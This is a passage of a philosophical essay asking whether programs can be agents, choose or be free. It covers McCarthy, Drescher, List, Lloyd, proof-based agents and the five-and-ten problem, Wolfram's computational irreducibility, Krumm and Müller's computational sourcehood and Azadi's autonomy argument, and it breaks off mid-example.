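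This view explains why the thermostat's goal seems borrowed, but a goal that comes from outside a system may still belong to it. Evolution, for example, gave people the desires to eat and to avoid pain without their choosing them. Dennett would look at how richly a system is connected to the world, not at where its goal came from. He imagines giving a thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, but each addition makes the system harder to use for anything except heating rooms. In his view, these connections make it reasonable to say that the system has beliefs about heat, and they don't require it to be alive.

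Software could also maintain itself to some extent, for example by earning money, paying for its own server and making backup copies. Jaeger could reply that it still doesn't build the machine it runs on. We can ignore this objection if we call the program an agent only to predict what it will do next, but not if we want to know whether anything can go well or badly for it.

Self-maintenance doesn't depend on unpredictability either. A candle flame keeps itself going and flickers unpredictably, but it doesn't steer towards fuel. Some bacteria swim towards sugar, and biologists can predict which way a population of them will drift. Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman have argued that nobody can list in advance all the uses an organism may find for the things around it. If so, living agents will sometimes be unpredictable because of what they can do, but a flame's flickering still wouldn't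 make it an agent.

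## What makes a program a chooser

To choose, a system has to represent several options, compare them and select one based on that comparison. A system can pursue a goal without comparing ways to reach it. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is after food, but it may simply be reacting to what it sees. A pseudorandom generator can output 0 or 1, but it doesn't choose between them, because nothing in it represents the two digits as alternatives or rates one above the other. The random draw that determines a language model's next word isn't a choice either, for the same reason, though the rest of the model may or may not compare options.

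### Looking ahead and looking up

For the AI pioneer McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, choosing takes two stages. The first works out the possible actions and the consequences of each. The second finds the action with the most preferred consequences and does it. His example is a man called greedy John, whose situation comes down to four statements:

1. If John does A1, he will have $2 million.
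2. If John does A2, he will have $1 million.
3. John prefers situations in which he has more money.
4. John does whichever action leads to the situation he prefers.

The first three statements leave open what John will do, but all four together imply that he does A1. John's decision is deterministic, but he reaches it using a theory that contains two possible futures. McCarthy calls this "simple deterministic free will". He deliberately leaves out much of what people associate with free will, such as praise, blame and the awareness of having a choice.

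On this account, whether a program chooses depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. Most programs that play noughts and crosses consider the available moves and what would follow from each. The game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store the right move for every position in a table, and the program would only have to look it up. Ken Thompson built programs that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces in this way. The two kinds of program can make exactly the same moves, so an opponent would find them equally predictable, but McCarthy holds that only the one that looks ahead is choosing. If he is right, unpredictability can't be what distinguishes a chooser from a non-chooser. (Someone did have to compare the moves once in order to fill in the table, much as a thermostat's designers did its adapting for it.)

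People switch between comparing options and reacting automatically. McCarthy notes that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic reaction, which is faster. Blinking when something flies at your eye isn't a choice in his sense, but deciding whether to push through a thorn bush is, if you weigh the danger against the advantages.

An engineer can inspect a program's code to see which method it uses. An animal's method is harder to determine, so McCarthy proposed an experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize bounces off a series of baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. With a single baffle, the ape could learn which way to push for each setting. Six baffles have 64 combinations of settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them could get the prize in the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we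 could reasonably conclude that it was following the bounces in its head. This would be good evidence but not proof, because the ape might have found a simple rule that covers all 64.

### Choosing when the outcome is already fixed

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2009) argues that a machine can really choose even if its every step follows from the one before, though many people feel it can't. He imagines a virtual world where an agent has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and would fall if it went left, so it goes right. The program that runs the world fixed all of this from the start.

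Drescher considers choice a kind of computation. When a computer adds up a list of numbers, the total is fixed in advance, but the computer still does the addition. Similarly, an agent looking for fruit might be certain never to go left, partly because of its reasoning about what would happen if it did. If it instead believed that nothing it did could matter because the future was already fixed, it would get less fruit.

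This shows that comparing options is useful in a deterministic world, but not that the agent was able to go left, which is what many incompatibilists want to know. Drescher admits that he has no full theory of what "would happen if" means when the "if" is something the agent will never do.

### List's conditions and the levels of description

List's three conditions for free will are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. The second requires that the agent could have done something else, and the third that its intentions make the difference to what it does. Someone's intention to vote yes controls the raising of their arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would have gone up again with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of every neuron is too detailed to play this role, since the arm would also have gone up with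 many slightly different brain states. By the same standard, a route planner's goal of avoiding tolls controls its route if removing the goal would change the route and keeping it would lead to a toll-free route on similar journeys.

Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a deterministic program. List argues that a system can have only one possible future when described in full detail but several when described more coarsely. Suppose a system has four detailed states, and state 1 always leads to state 3 while state 2 always leads to state 4. An observer who can't tell 1 from 2 knows only that the system is in "1 or 2". From that coarser state, both 3 and 4 are possible, although each detailed state leads to only one of them. List holds that agency belongs to the coarser level, where we talk about beliefs and goals instead of logic gates, so the possibilities at that level are the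 ones that matter for free will.

The weather has such possibilities too, yet it doesn't choose to rain. The same pressure and temperature readings may come before rain on one day and sunshine on another, because they leave out countless details about the air. List accepts that the point about levels applies to any system we can describe at more than one level, but he counts the possibilities as options only if the system is best explained as an agent. Such explanations assume that the system has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals and picks one on that basis. Economists explain shoppers this way, but we can explain the weather without treating it as an agent.

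This reply works, but it means that agency, rather than the openness of the coarse description, turns possibilities into options. That openness may even disappear when we describe an agent well. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, as his friends can predict. He insists that he still has a choice. But a description that includes his tastes seems to leave only one future, even though it omits his neurons. He seems to have a choice because he has a menu and would have ordered wine if he had preferred it.

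### Lloyd's theorems about deciders

Lloyd starts from the person making the decision, who often doesn't know how it will turn out. He draws four conclusions about deciders whose reasoning a computer could simulate:

1. No general technique can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision.
2. If deciders have a time limit, any general technique for predicting them must sometimes take longer than they do.
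3. A decider that can simulate any other decider, including itself, cannot answer every question about its own future behaviour.
4. Such a decider, if it has a time limit, takes longer to simulate its own decision than to make it.

The first and third conclusions come from the halting problem, and the second and fourth from the corresponding theorem about time limits. They prove that no general method always predicts faster than the deciders decide. The fourth leaves out the word "sometimes", which its proof requires.

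Lloyd infers that this is why people feel free, but the story he offers in support seems to count against the idea. For years, he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew what he would order. Lloyd tells the story to show that other people may be able to predict a choice that we can't. But he could have predicted his order too, by assuming it would be the same as last time. No theorem prevented him from doing so, and so the theorems can't explain why he felt free to order something else.

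He also proposes a test that deciders can give themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will, and that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. The accusation of lying is fair only if the fourth question means *all* of one's decisions, since most people can correctly predict that they won't rob a bank tomorrow.

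A thermostat fails the test because it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and can't model anything. A phone's operating system does better because it decides which programs run and how much memory each program, including itself, gets. It could also simulate any other computer if someone kept adding memory. Lloyd imagines a conversation in which the system explains that it has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide, then crashes when the user asks whether it decides of its own free will.

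Lloyd concludes that the operating system seems to meet the criteria for free will, though he doesn't think this would make it conscious. But the test is about whether a decider is likely to *believe* it is free, and a system can be unable to predict itself without having any beliefs about freedom. Concluding that a system feels free because it can't know its decisions in advance requires a claim about psychology that isn't in the theorems. Lloyd also notes that a trivial program could print "yes, yes, yes, no" in response to any four questions.

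### Where the feeling of freedom comes from

Blum and Blum offer a different psychological explanation, based on their model of a conscious machine. In it, many processors run at once and compete to put a small piece of information into a shared memory, which broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. To choose a chess move, the machine broadcasts questions such as "Which move should I make?" and "If I do this, then what?" Processors respond with suggestions, and the best of these compete in turn.

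In Blum and Blum's account, the machine takes time to compare its possible moves. Until it finishes, it knows that it has several moves available and will make the one it judges best, but it doesn't know which one that will be. They identify the feeling of free will with this conscious comparison. Most of the processing never reaches the shared memory, so a decision may seem to the machine to come from nowhere. The machine can still take credit for the decision because it came from inside the machine.

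Everyday cases seem to support this explanation over Lloyd's. People can't predict when they will next sneeze, but they don't feel free when they sneeze, because they aren't comparing options. Lloyd could have predicted what he would order for lunch and still felt free, because he was comparing the dishes on the menu.

Philosophers also disagree about what people feel when they deliberate. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, compare several interpretations. On one, people feel that they could do otherwise with everything else exactly the same, which would be an illusion if determinism were true. On another, the options feel open only because nothing the person knows or believes has ruled them out. That feeling could be accurate in a deterministic world. This interpretation also preserves part of Lloyd's idea, since the feeling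 depends on what the decider doesn't yet know. Benjamin Libet's experiments don't settle the matter. Libet recorded when people became aware of wanting to move a finger or wrist, and as Honma and colleagues point out, the participants weren't weighing reasons for and against anything.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some decision theorists hold that not knowing what you will do is part of deciding, and that someone deliberating shouldn't even assign probabilities to her options. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in 1977, and Levi (2007) defends it with an argument about bets in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

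Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee and prefers tea. Someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she orders tea. She should be willing to pay £9.99 for it, because she can then order tea and make a penny. The same is true of any price up to £10, however likely she previously thought she was to order tea. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability, she must be certain that she will order tea. But Levi holds that something is an option only if the person choosing regards it as a serious possibility. Coffee would then not be an option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by rejecting the assumption that her probabilities for her own options should guide her bets while she deliberates.

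Rabinowicz (2002) objected to such arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* He argued that being willing to buy the bet *and* order tea doesn't show what she would pay for the bet on its own. If she had any doubt about whether she would order tea, she might be wary of the bet. Levi replied that there is no room for that doubt while she is deliberating, because she then controls both the order and the bet, and that if she doesn't control the order, she isn't deliberating about it. This exchange seems to show that bets are a poor way to measure a deliberating person's expectations, not that she has none.

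Levi concedes that assigning such probabilities isn't incoherent, but he and Spohn think it is useless because the probabilities play no part in working out which option is best. A chess engine may have a use for them. It can track the move it ranks best and stop searching early if that move has stayed the same for a long time, since further search probably won't change it. The engine is then using a forecast of its own decision while still making it. Levi could answer that the forecast helps it decide how long to search, which is a different decision from which move to make.

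James Joyce and Alan Hájek also defend assigning probabilities to one's own options. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek argues against many of the main reasons for banning this. One of his objections is that the ban would spread to events that depend on the choice. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. He also finds it strange that onlookers could have probabilities for his choice while he, who knows more about his own mind, could not.

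Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, take a middle position. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, and imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. Other people may have a figure because they lack her new evidence and have nothing to reconsider. A person who is deliberating is likewise updating her view of what she will do, so a temporary gap in her probabilities is harmless. Liu and Price add that the old 75% may survive as a record in Marple's memory, and that the dispute is partly about whether to call such a record a probability. The same seems true of programs, since whether the chess engine has a probability for its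 next move or only a provisional favourite makes no difference to how it chooses.

None of this prevents *other* people from predicting a choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that if an agent is free to choose, nobody can always predict what it will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in its decisions. Nobody can always predict an agent that, like the box with two lights, receives the prediction and does the opposite, but someone can predict a deterministic chess program by copying it and running the copy in secret.

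### Agents that reason about their own code

Choice and the limits of proof are more closely linked in programs that decide by proving theorems about themselves. Such a program has access to its own code and the code of the world it runs in. For each action, it looks for a proof that "if I do this, I will get that much", then takes the action with the best proven result. Researchers have studied these agents using formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

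Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) explains how this can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take 5 or 10 and gets the amount it takes, so it should take 10. But in ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent could prove that it will take 5, it could also prove "if I take 10, I get 0", because it will not take 10. It would then compare 5 with 0 and take 5.

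This can happen because, by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Here X is the statement that the agent takes 5.

1. The system proves that taking 5 yields 5.
2. Suppose X is provable. Then it is also provable that the agent does not take 10, and therefore that taking 10 yields 0.
3. If the agent finds that proof before it finds the proof that taking 10 yields 10, it will take 5.
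4. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X, and the agent takes 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Even "if I take 10, I get 0" is true, because the agent doesn't take 10. Step 3 works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it will find proofs. Otherwise, the same reasoning could also prove that it takes 10, which would be a contradiction.

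Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy that became known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether the system proves that the agent will *not* take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) used the rule in an agent that has an imaginary device that can always tell whether a statement is provable.

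To see why the rule works, suppose the system proved "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". It can also prove from the code of the world that taking 10 yields 10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take 10, so the system would prove that too. The rule would then make the agent take 10, and the system would have proved something false. This never happens if the system is sound, meaning it proves only truths. The rule is therefore never triggered, and the agent finds only the sensible proofs, compares 5 with 10 and takes 10.

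The agent's system can't prove that the agent will take 10, because it would then also prove that the agent won't take 5, and the rule would make the agent take 5. In Slepnev's words, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". But the reasoning in the previous paragraph does show that the agent will take 10. A stronger theory, such as standard set theory, can predict this because it can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The unpredictability is relative to the predictor, which here is the agent's own proof system.

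In Slepnev's example, a world program puts 1,000 in one box, then runs the agent's code and puts 1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The agent proves that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000, so it takes only the second. The agent has compared its options and picked the better one, even though the world program predicted its choice perfectly.

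Benson-Tilsen shows that, for some simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only a strategy equivalent to the chicken rule guarantees the best result. He still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Agents that reason with probabilities have a similar problem, since they can't work out what to expect from an action they are certain they won't take, but the rule doesn't carry over to them easily. Some later proof-based agents, formulated in provability logic, don't need the rule.

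Choosers in general don't need it either. McCarthy's statements about greedy John already imply that he does A1, but he can still compare the two actions, because statement 2 gives the result of A2 separately and does not become trivial when John does something else. A chess engine similarly works out what would follow from each move by applying the rules of chess, without predicting what its own code will do. Benson-Tilsen notes that the five-and-ten agent could also evaluate its options correctly by considering what would happen if other policies were in its place. Researchers use the riskier method because they are interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves and account for the copies deciding the same way.

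An act can also be unprovable without being a choice. A comment on Slepnev's post describes a program that, roughly, outputs 1 if a proof system proves that the program outputs 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the system is sound, it can't prove that the program outputs 0, because the program would then output 1. So the program outputs 0, and the system can never prove it. But the program doesn't compare 0 and 1 or prefer either of them.

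### When the options are equally good

Comparing options doesn't always identify a single best one. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. Programmers avoid this easily. When several actions tie for best, Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the highest-numbered one, and another program might pick one at random. The first method is entirely predictable and the second may not be, but neither provides a reason to prefer the chosen action over the others that tied.

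Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that agents can break ties in a better way than choosing at random. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally strong reasons to become a trapeze artist or a philosopher. Tossing a coin would be a poor way to settle something so important, and going over the same reasons again may not help. Chang thinks the person can instead *make* something a reason by committing to it. The person might decide that her secret love of sequins will count in favour of the trapeze, which gives her more reason to choose that career and partly settles what kind of person she is. Swanepoel and Corks consider this ability a hallmark of agency and hold that current AI tie-breaking methods lack it.

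Other philosophers doubt that people break ties by reasoning. Peter Stone, for example, thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, people have to use something else, such as picking or randomising. People often just pick when little is at stake, as with two kinds of milk for their coffee, and they are still agents when they do.

Software might be able to do what Chang describes. After a tie, a program could give extra weight to some feature of one option, store the new weight and apply it in later decisions. Swanepoel and Corks could reply that the program wouldn't care about the feature, and that a changed weight is not a commitment. A random tie-break doesn't change the weight, so the program is no more likely to pick the trapeze the next time. Making a reason can also be predictable, since a friend who knows about the sequins might guess which career she will choose before she does.

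## Whether having no shortcut makes a program the source of its acts

Having no shortcut is not enough for agency, but it might be enough for sourcehood, the condition that an act originates in the agent. Wolfram makes a claim like this about human brains, and the physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller have tried to find a precise version that applies to programs.

### Wolfram's argument

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram tries to explain how people can follow definite laws and yet seem to decide freely. His argument has four steps:

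1. The parts of a brain follow definite rules.
2. The computation they perform is irreducible.
3. No simpler law therefore describes what the brain as a whole will do, and its behaviour seems free of the underlying rules.
4. It is then reasonable to hold the process itself responsible for the behaviour, and since the process is part of us, to hold us responsible.

Wolfram offers some evidence for step 1. The electrical pulses of nerve cells at first looked largely random, but he reports that more extensive measurements increasingly pointed to precise deterministic rules. He only "suspects" that step 2 is true. Nobody has proved even that Rule 30 is irreducible, so a proof about brains is a long way off.

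Step 3 depends on what makes behaviour seem free. Wolfram thinks that, in practice, behaviour seems free mainly when we can't readily predict it. People dismiss an animal's simple responses as reflexes but suspect some kind of freedom behind anything more complicated, because they assume that definite rules can't produce real unpredictability. In an interview reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram (and I) on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), he blames this assumption for the robots of 1950s science fiction, which talk logically and act stupidly. Rule 30 shows that definite rules can produce real unpredictability, so we don't need fate or quantum chance to explain why people are hard to predict.

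Up to this point, Wolfram writes of "apparent" freedom. Step 4 goes further and comes from a note to the book, Wolfram Science's *Responsibility [and free will]*. There he calls the processes in our brains "what is really responsible for our actions". He says his explanation reconciles definite rules with the legal idea that people deserve punishment for choices they made with free will. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that humans can "in a meaningful way show free will".

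Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. If outside causes fixed the brain's rules and its starting state, they did so whether or not anyone can foresee the result. In the same note, he says that young children are less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated. This is hard to reconcile with his principle of computational equivalence, which suggests that a four-year-old's computations are as sophisticated as an adult's, since neither behaves in an obviously simple way.

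In another note, Wolfram relates the amount of free will in a decision to the amount of computation needed to reach it. By that measure, a long run of Rule 30 has a great deal of free will even though it compares no options, while McCarthy's greedy John has almost none when he compares the sums and picks the larger.

In his February 2026 essay *What Ultimately Is There?*, Wolfram still describes irreducibility as what separates rules from the behaviour they produce. He adds that the behaviour will look random to an observer with limited computing power. He is cautious about freedom, writing that we control which observations we make "insofar as we view ourselves as having free will". The Wolfram Institute, which he founded, also treats the matter as open. Its *Computational Metaphysics* includes among its core questions how irreducibility relates to "real or apparent free will".

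### Apparent and actual freedom

The logician Selmer Bringsjord objects that a will can seem free without being free. Krumm and Müller quote him calling Wolfram's explanation "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong", meaning that it is right about what we can know but not about whether we are free. Bringsjord adds that Wolfram never hints that our decisions are in fact free. This is an overstatement, given Wolfram's passages about responsibility and "meaningful" free will, but Wolfram doesn't explain there why a will that seems free would be free. Responding to the 2012 interview, the biologist Jerry Coyne similarly objected that unpredictable choices are still determined, just as chaotic systems are.

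Jason Cawley, who researched historical and philosophical topics for the book, gave a more modest reading of it in a talk that Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Jason Cawley* (2003) summarises. On his reading, Wolfram is mainly arguing against the views that the will has no causes and that some simple scheme describes what people will do. Cawley thought both views confuse being free with being unpredictable. When someone asked how Wolfram could discuss free will without saying what distinguishes systems that have a will, Cawley answered that Wolfram was only assessing unpredictability as one piece of evidence in the debate.

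Wolfram's comparison with Augustine fits this reading. In a historical note, Wolfram Science's *History [of ideas about free will]*, he describes Augustine's suggestion that God might know the whole future although humans can't, and calls it a very rough analogue of his own explanation. If God knows what someone will do, their future is open only in the sense that other people don't know it. This explains why the person seems free to others, but not whether the person is free.

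### Rivers, weather and Rule 30

Wolfram's argument also seems to apply to things that nobody holds responsible. Suppose a turbulent river overturns a canoe. The water follows definite rules, and Wolfram argues that most of the randomness in a turbulent fluid arises inside the fluid. He also thinks irreducibility probably explains most of the difficulty of forecasting the weather. If an irreducible process inside a person makes the person responsible, it is unclear why the same kind of process inside the river doesn't make the river responsible for overturning the canoe.

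Wolfram captions a picture of a cellular automaton as showing "an analog of free will", and writes that one might well say the automaton "just decides to do this or that". He takes seriously the everyday remark that the weather has a mind of its own. He doubts that anyone can define intelligence in general without relying on details specific to humans, so he has no general test that would exclude the weather.

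Wolfram does set one limit in a note on will and purpose, where he says that behaviour can be too random to seem willed, as when a muscle twitches. Coherence and consistency, at least for a short time, seem to matter most. He finds these in the automata he calls class 4, such as Rule 110, where lasting structures move about and collide, but not in class 3, where behaviour looks random throughout. Rule 30 belongs to class 3, so this limit excludes it. But if coherence is needed as well, irreducibility isn't sufficient by itself. Coherence doesn't seem to be enough either, because the moving structures in Rule 110 have no goals, and neither does an eddy in a river, which can keep its shape for minutes.

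### John the cook and the computer in the safe

Krumm and Müller wanted a property that concerns actual freedom, not just the appearance of it. They start with a thought experiment about John, a talented and emotional cook who picks his breakfast from thousands of dishes. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other mornings he remembers travelling in Vietnam and makes pho.

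Krumm and Müller imagine scientists scanning John's home one evening with perfect accuracy, including his brain and body. The scientists lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates the night and the following morning. Krumm and Müller assume that physics is deterministic and that a computer can reproduce it exactly, so the simulation correctly predicts that John will have an omelette for breakfast. The scientists might then tell John that the state of his home the evening before determined his breakfast, and that his thoughts and feelings that morning had nothing to do with it.

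Krumm and Müller argue that the scientists would not be justified in saying this, even if the simulation finished long before breakfast. If the computer could have got the right answer without representing John's thoughts about his wife in some form, by a shortcut or some unrelated method, John may be right to worry. But if every successful simulation has to represent those thoughts, we can identify John with the structures in his brain that carry out his thinking, and not with the matter they are made of. In that case, the safe contained a second copy of John, and his thoughts produced the decision there too.

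A process has computational sourcehood if reproducing its outputs typically requires going through a near-exact copy of its steps, including everything that matters to how it works. Irreducibility rules out much faster methods, and computational sourcehood also rules out slow methods that work differently. For example, a method that took a thousand years to predict John's breakfast wouldn't be a shortcut, but if it never represented his memories, it would show that the prediction didn't need them.

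Krumm and Müller turn this into a claim about Turing machines. John is a machine that takes last night's state as its input, and the computer in the safe is a universal machine that receives a description of John. They conjecture that there is a large class of machines that a universal machine can reproduce, on most inputs, only by going through copies of their successive states.

### When one machine simulates another

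Universal machines in textbooks work this way. Krumm and Müller describe one by Fred Hennie, which divides its tape into three regions. The first holds the current state and symbol of the simulated machine, the second holds that machine's rules, and the third holds its tape. To simulate one step, Hennie's machine copies the current state and symbol into the first region, finds the rule that begins with them, and updates the third region.

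It writes each number k as k + 1 ones, with a zero between numbers. For example, when the earlier machine that adds one to a row of strokes is in state 0 and reads a stroke (1), it leaves the stroke (1), moves right (1) and stays in state 0. That rule is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 in numbers, which becomes 101101101101. After each simulated step, anyone can read the simulated machine's full state by finding the markers between the regions and counting ones.

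To ask whether every universal machine does something similar, Krumm and Müller need a definition of simulation. Suppose we have a set of permitted decoding functions. Machine B simulates machine A, written A ⪯ B, if one of these functions can extract A's history from B's in the following way:

1. Run B and apply the function to each of its states in turn.
2. Whenever the function reports "no valid state", for instance because B is halfway through simulating a step, ignore the result.
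3. The remaining results must be exactly A's successive states, in order.

The same function has to work for every input. A universal machine also receives A's description. Every machine simulates itself. If C simulates B and B simulates A, then C simulates A, because we can apply one decoding function after the other. These two properties make simulation a preorder.

The simplest version of the conjecture, that every universal machine simulates, in this sense, every machine whose description it receives, is false. For example, a machine could receive an input of L symbols, work out the 2^L-th prime number, and then halt without printing anything. A universal machine that recognised this machine's description could halt at once, also printing nothing, and so produce the correct output without computing the prime. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class of machines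 that excludes trivial and extremely inefficient ones.

### The clock and the encrypted tape

The harder problem is deciding which decoding functions to permit. If the only permitted function leaves every state unchanged, a machine simulates only machines that go through exactly the same states. Even Hennie's machine then fails to simulate another machine, because its tape contains a description of that machine as well as that machine's input.

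Allowing every computable function that always gives an answer to serve as a decoding function is too generous. Krumm and Müller show this with a clock machine, which ignores its input and counts its steps, for example by writing another 1 at each step. For any program A, we can define a decoding function that reads the input, counts the 1s and runs A for that many steps. When the clock has taken 500 steps, the function gives A's state after 500 steps. The clock therefore counts as simulating every program, although only the decoding function runs them. It is as if the safe contained only last night's scan and a clock, and a technician worked out John's state from the scan whenever someone asked.

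Permitting only fast functions doesn't solve this. Any time limit has to let a decoding function read the tape, and reading 500 ones takes about as long as running A for 500 steps.

Some universal machines also need decoding functions that are very slow. Krumm and Müller describe one that simulates other machines step by step but encrypts their work tape, apart from the cell in use. In this small example, the machine reverses a stored bit wherever the key is 1, and brackets mark the cell in use:

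```
Simulated tape             1   0   1   1
Key                        0   1   1   0
Stored, using cell 2       1  [0]  0   1
Stored, using cell 3       1   1  [1]  1
```

To move from cell 2 to cell 3, the machine encrypts cell 2, decrypts cell 3 and erases its intermediate calculations. Krumm and Müller choose a key whose bits take an exponentially long time to compute. At most two cells are unencrypted at any moment, so a function that recovers the whole tape has to compute nearly all of the key. Such a function should not be called simple, even though the machine goes through the other machine's steps one by one.

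They present this as an informal argument that depends on several assumptions. For example, the decoding function must read what the machine has already simulated and not run the simulation itself. There must also be no easier way to recover the encrypted bits. This assumption would fail if the simulated machine were a clock that writes only 1s, because we could just count the cells.

### Decoding that preserves structure

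Krumm and Müller conclude that decoding functions should preserve structure, whether or not they are simple. Suppose a decoding function turns state b of machine B into state a of machine A. If we change a slightly, there should be a state close to b that decodes to the changed version. Hennie's machine passes this test, because changing one symbol on the simulated tape means changing only a few symbols on the machine's own tape. The encrypted machine seems to pass too, since flipping a simulated bit means flipping just one stored bit, whatever the key.

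A counting argument shows that the clock fails. Suppose A is a universal machine that prints 2^1000 bits from some 100-bit input before it halts. Flipping any one of the printed bits gives a state very close to the original, so there are 2^1000 such states. A state of the clock consists only of its input and the number of ticks. If we measure distance by adding up the changes to these two, fewer than 2^1000 clock states lie within 300 of the one we started from. At least one of A's slightly changed states therefore has no clock state nearby. These numbers are only an illustration, but the longest output of a universal machine that halts grows faster than any computable function of input length, so longer inputs can make the mismatch as large as we like.

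The final version of the conjecture is that every universal machine simulates every machine in the large class, using decoding functions that preserve structure. Krumm and Müller have not proved it or yet stated it exactly. They have no general definition of when two states are close, and suspect that counting changed symbols is the wrong one. They also don't specify which machines belong to the class, so nobody can check whether a brain would. They regard John's story as motivation for a technical question, not a complete philosophical argument, though they think that if no exact definition is possible, the idea probably doesn't work.

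The word "every" creates a further difficulty. Suppose two programs sort lists by different methods. Someone could build a universal machine that runs the second whenever it is given the first. It would always give the right output without going through the first program's states, so the first program would not have computational sourcehood. The same construction rules out the second program. So a program can qualify only if there is essentially one way to compute what it computes, which makes it harder to believe that the class is large. We could let each universal machine have its own exceptions, but then the computer in the safe might be one that treats John as an exception.

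### What sourcehood would establish

Suppose the conjecture is true and John's brain belongs to the class. The scientists would then be wrong to say that his thoughts had nothing to do with his breakfast, because they had to reproduce those thoughts to predict it. More generally, we could use computational sourcehood to identify whose computation produced an act. If a chess player cheats by secretly copying an engine's moves, anyone predicting those moves might have to reproduce the engine's search, but not the player's ideas about the position.

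Many compatibilists could accept this kind of sourcehood. It wouldn't satisfy incompatibilists who require an *ultimate* source, because causes from before John's birth were still sufficient for the omelette. This sourcehood also doesn't depend on how John came to have his thoughts. If someone had implanted a false memory of a Canadian wife, a successful simulation would have to include that memory too.

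Krumm and Müller chose to leave out deliberation, praise and blame, and their definition of computational sourcehood doesn't require a system to have goals. If Rule 30 turned out to have computational sourcehood, the colour of each cell would originate in the automaton's own computation, but the automaton still wouldn't be trying to achieve anything. Having computational sourcehood also doesn't settle whether a system meets List's conditions for free will, the first of which is intentional agency.

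Requiring computational sourcehood might even exclude programs that do choose. A universal machine could recognise the description of McCarthy's look-ahead program for noughts and crosses and use a table of moves instead of simulating the program. The program would then lack computational sourcehood, although it chooses every move.

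## Whether an autonomous system must be unpredictable

The lever program described earlier pursues a goal and adapts to its surroundings, yet anyone who knows the levers' rewards can predict every press. This suggests that an agent need not be unpredictable. Some writers nevertheless think that real autonomy, or free will, requires unpredictability. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, attempts a formal proof. Aaronson's argument is about free will and is based on physics.

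### Azadi's chain of theorems

Azadi models an agent as a machine with internal states, inputs, a rule for updating its state, a rule for acting, and a goal. Roughly, the agent is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

1. It has internal states that it maintains by its own logic.
2. What it does next depends partly on those states, and not only on its present input.
3. It can both read its environment and change it.

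From this definition Azadi derives a chain of implications:

autonomy → Turing-completeness → undecidability → computational irreducibility → unpredictability

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The three conditions resemble the parts of such a machine, with the agent's states as the machine's states, its update rule as the table of rules, and the environment as the tape. If an agent can run a universal machine, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent's computation will halt. Azadi argues that the agent's behaviour must then be irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it much faster than by simulating it, and concludes that unpredictability is part of what it means to be autonomous.

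One idea in the paper doesn't depend on the theorems. In a world without shortcuts, an agent can't work out its whole path to a goal in advance, so it has to respond to events as they happen. This seems right, but the agent need not be unpredictable just because the world is. A thermostat follows a rule that anyone can state in a sentence, yet it keeps a room warm in weather that nobody could forecast a month ahead.

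### A thermostat with a memory

The first step of the chain, from autonomy to Turing-completeness, seems to fail for very simple devices. One example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room falls to 19° and off when it reaches 21°. At 20° it leaves the heating as it was, so it has to remember whether the heating is on. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off.

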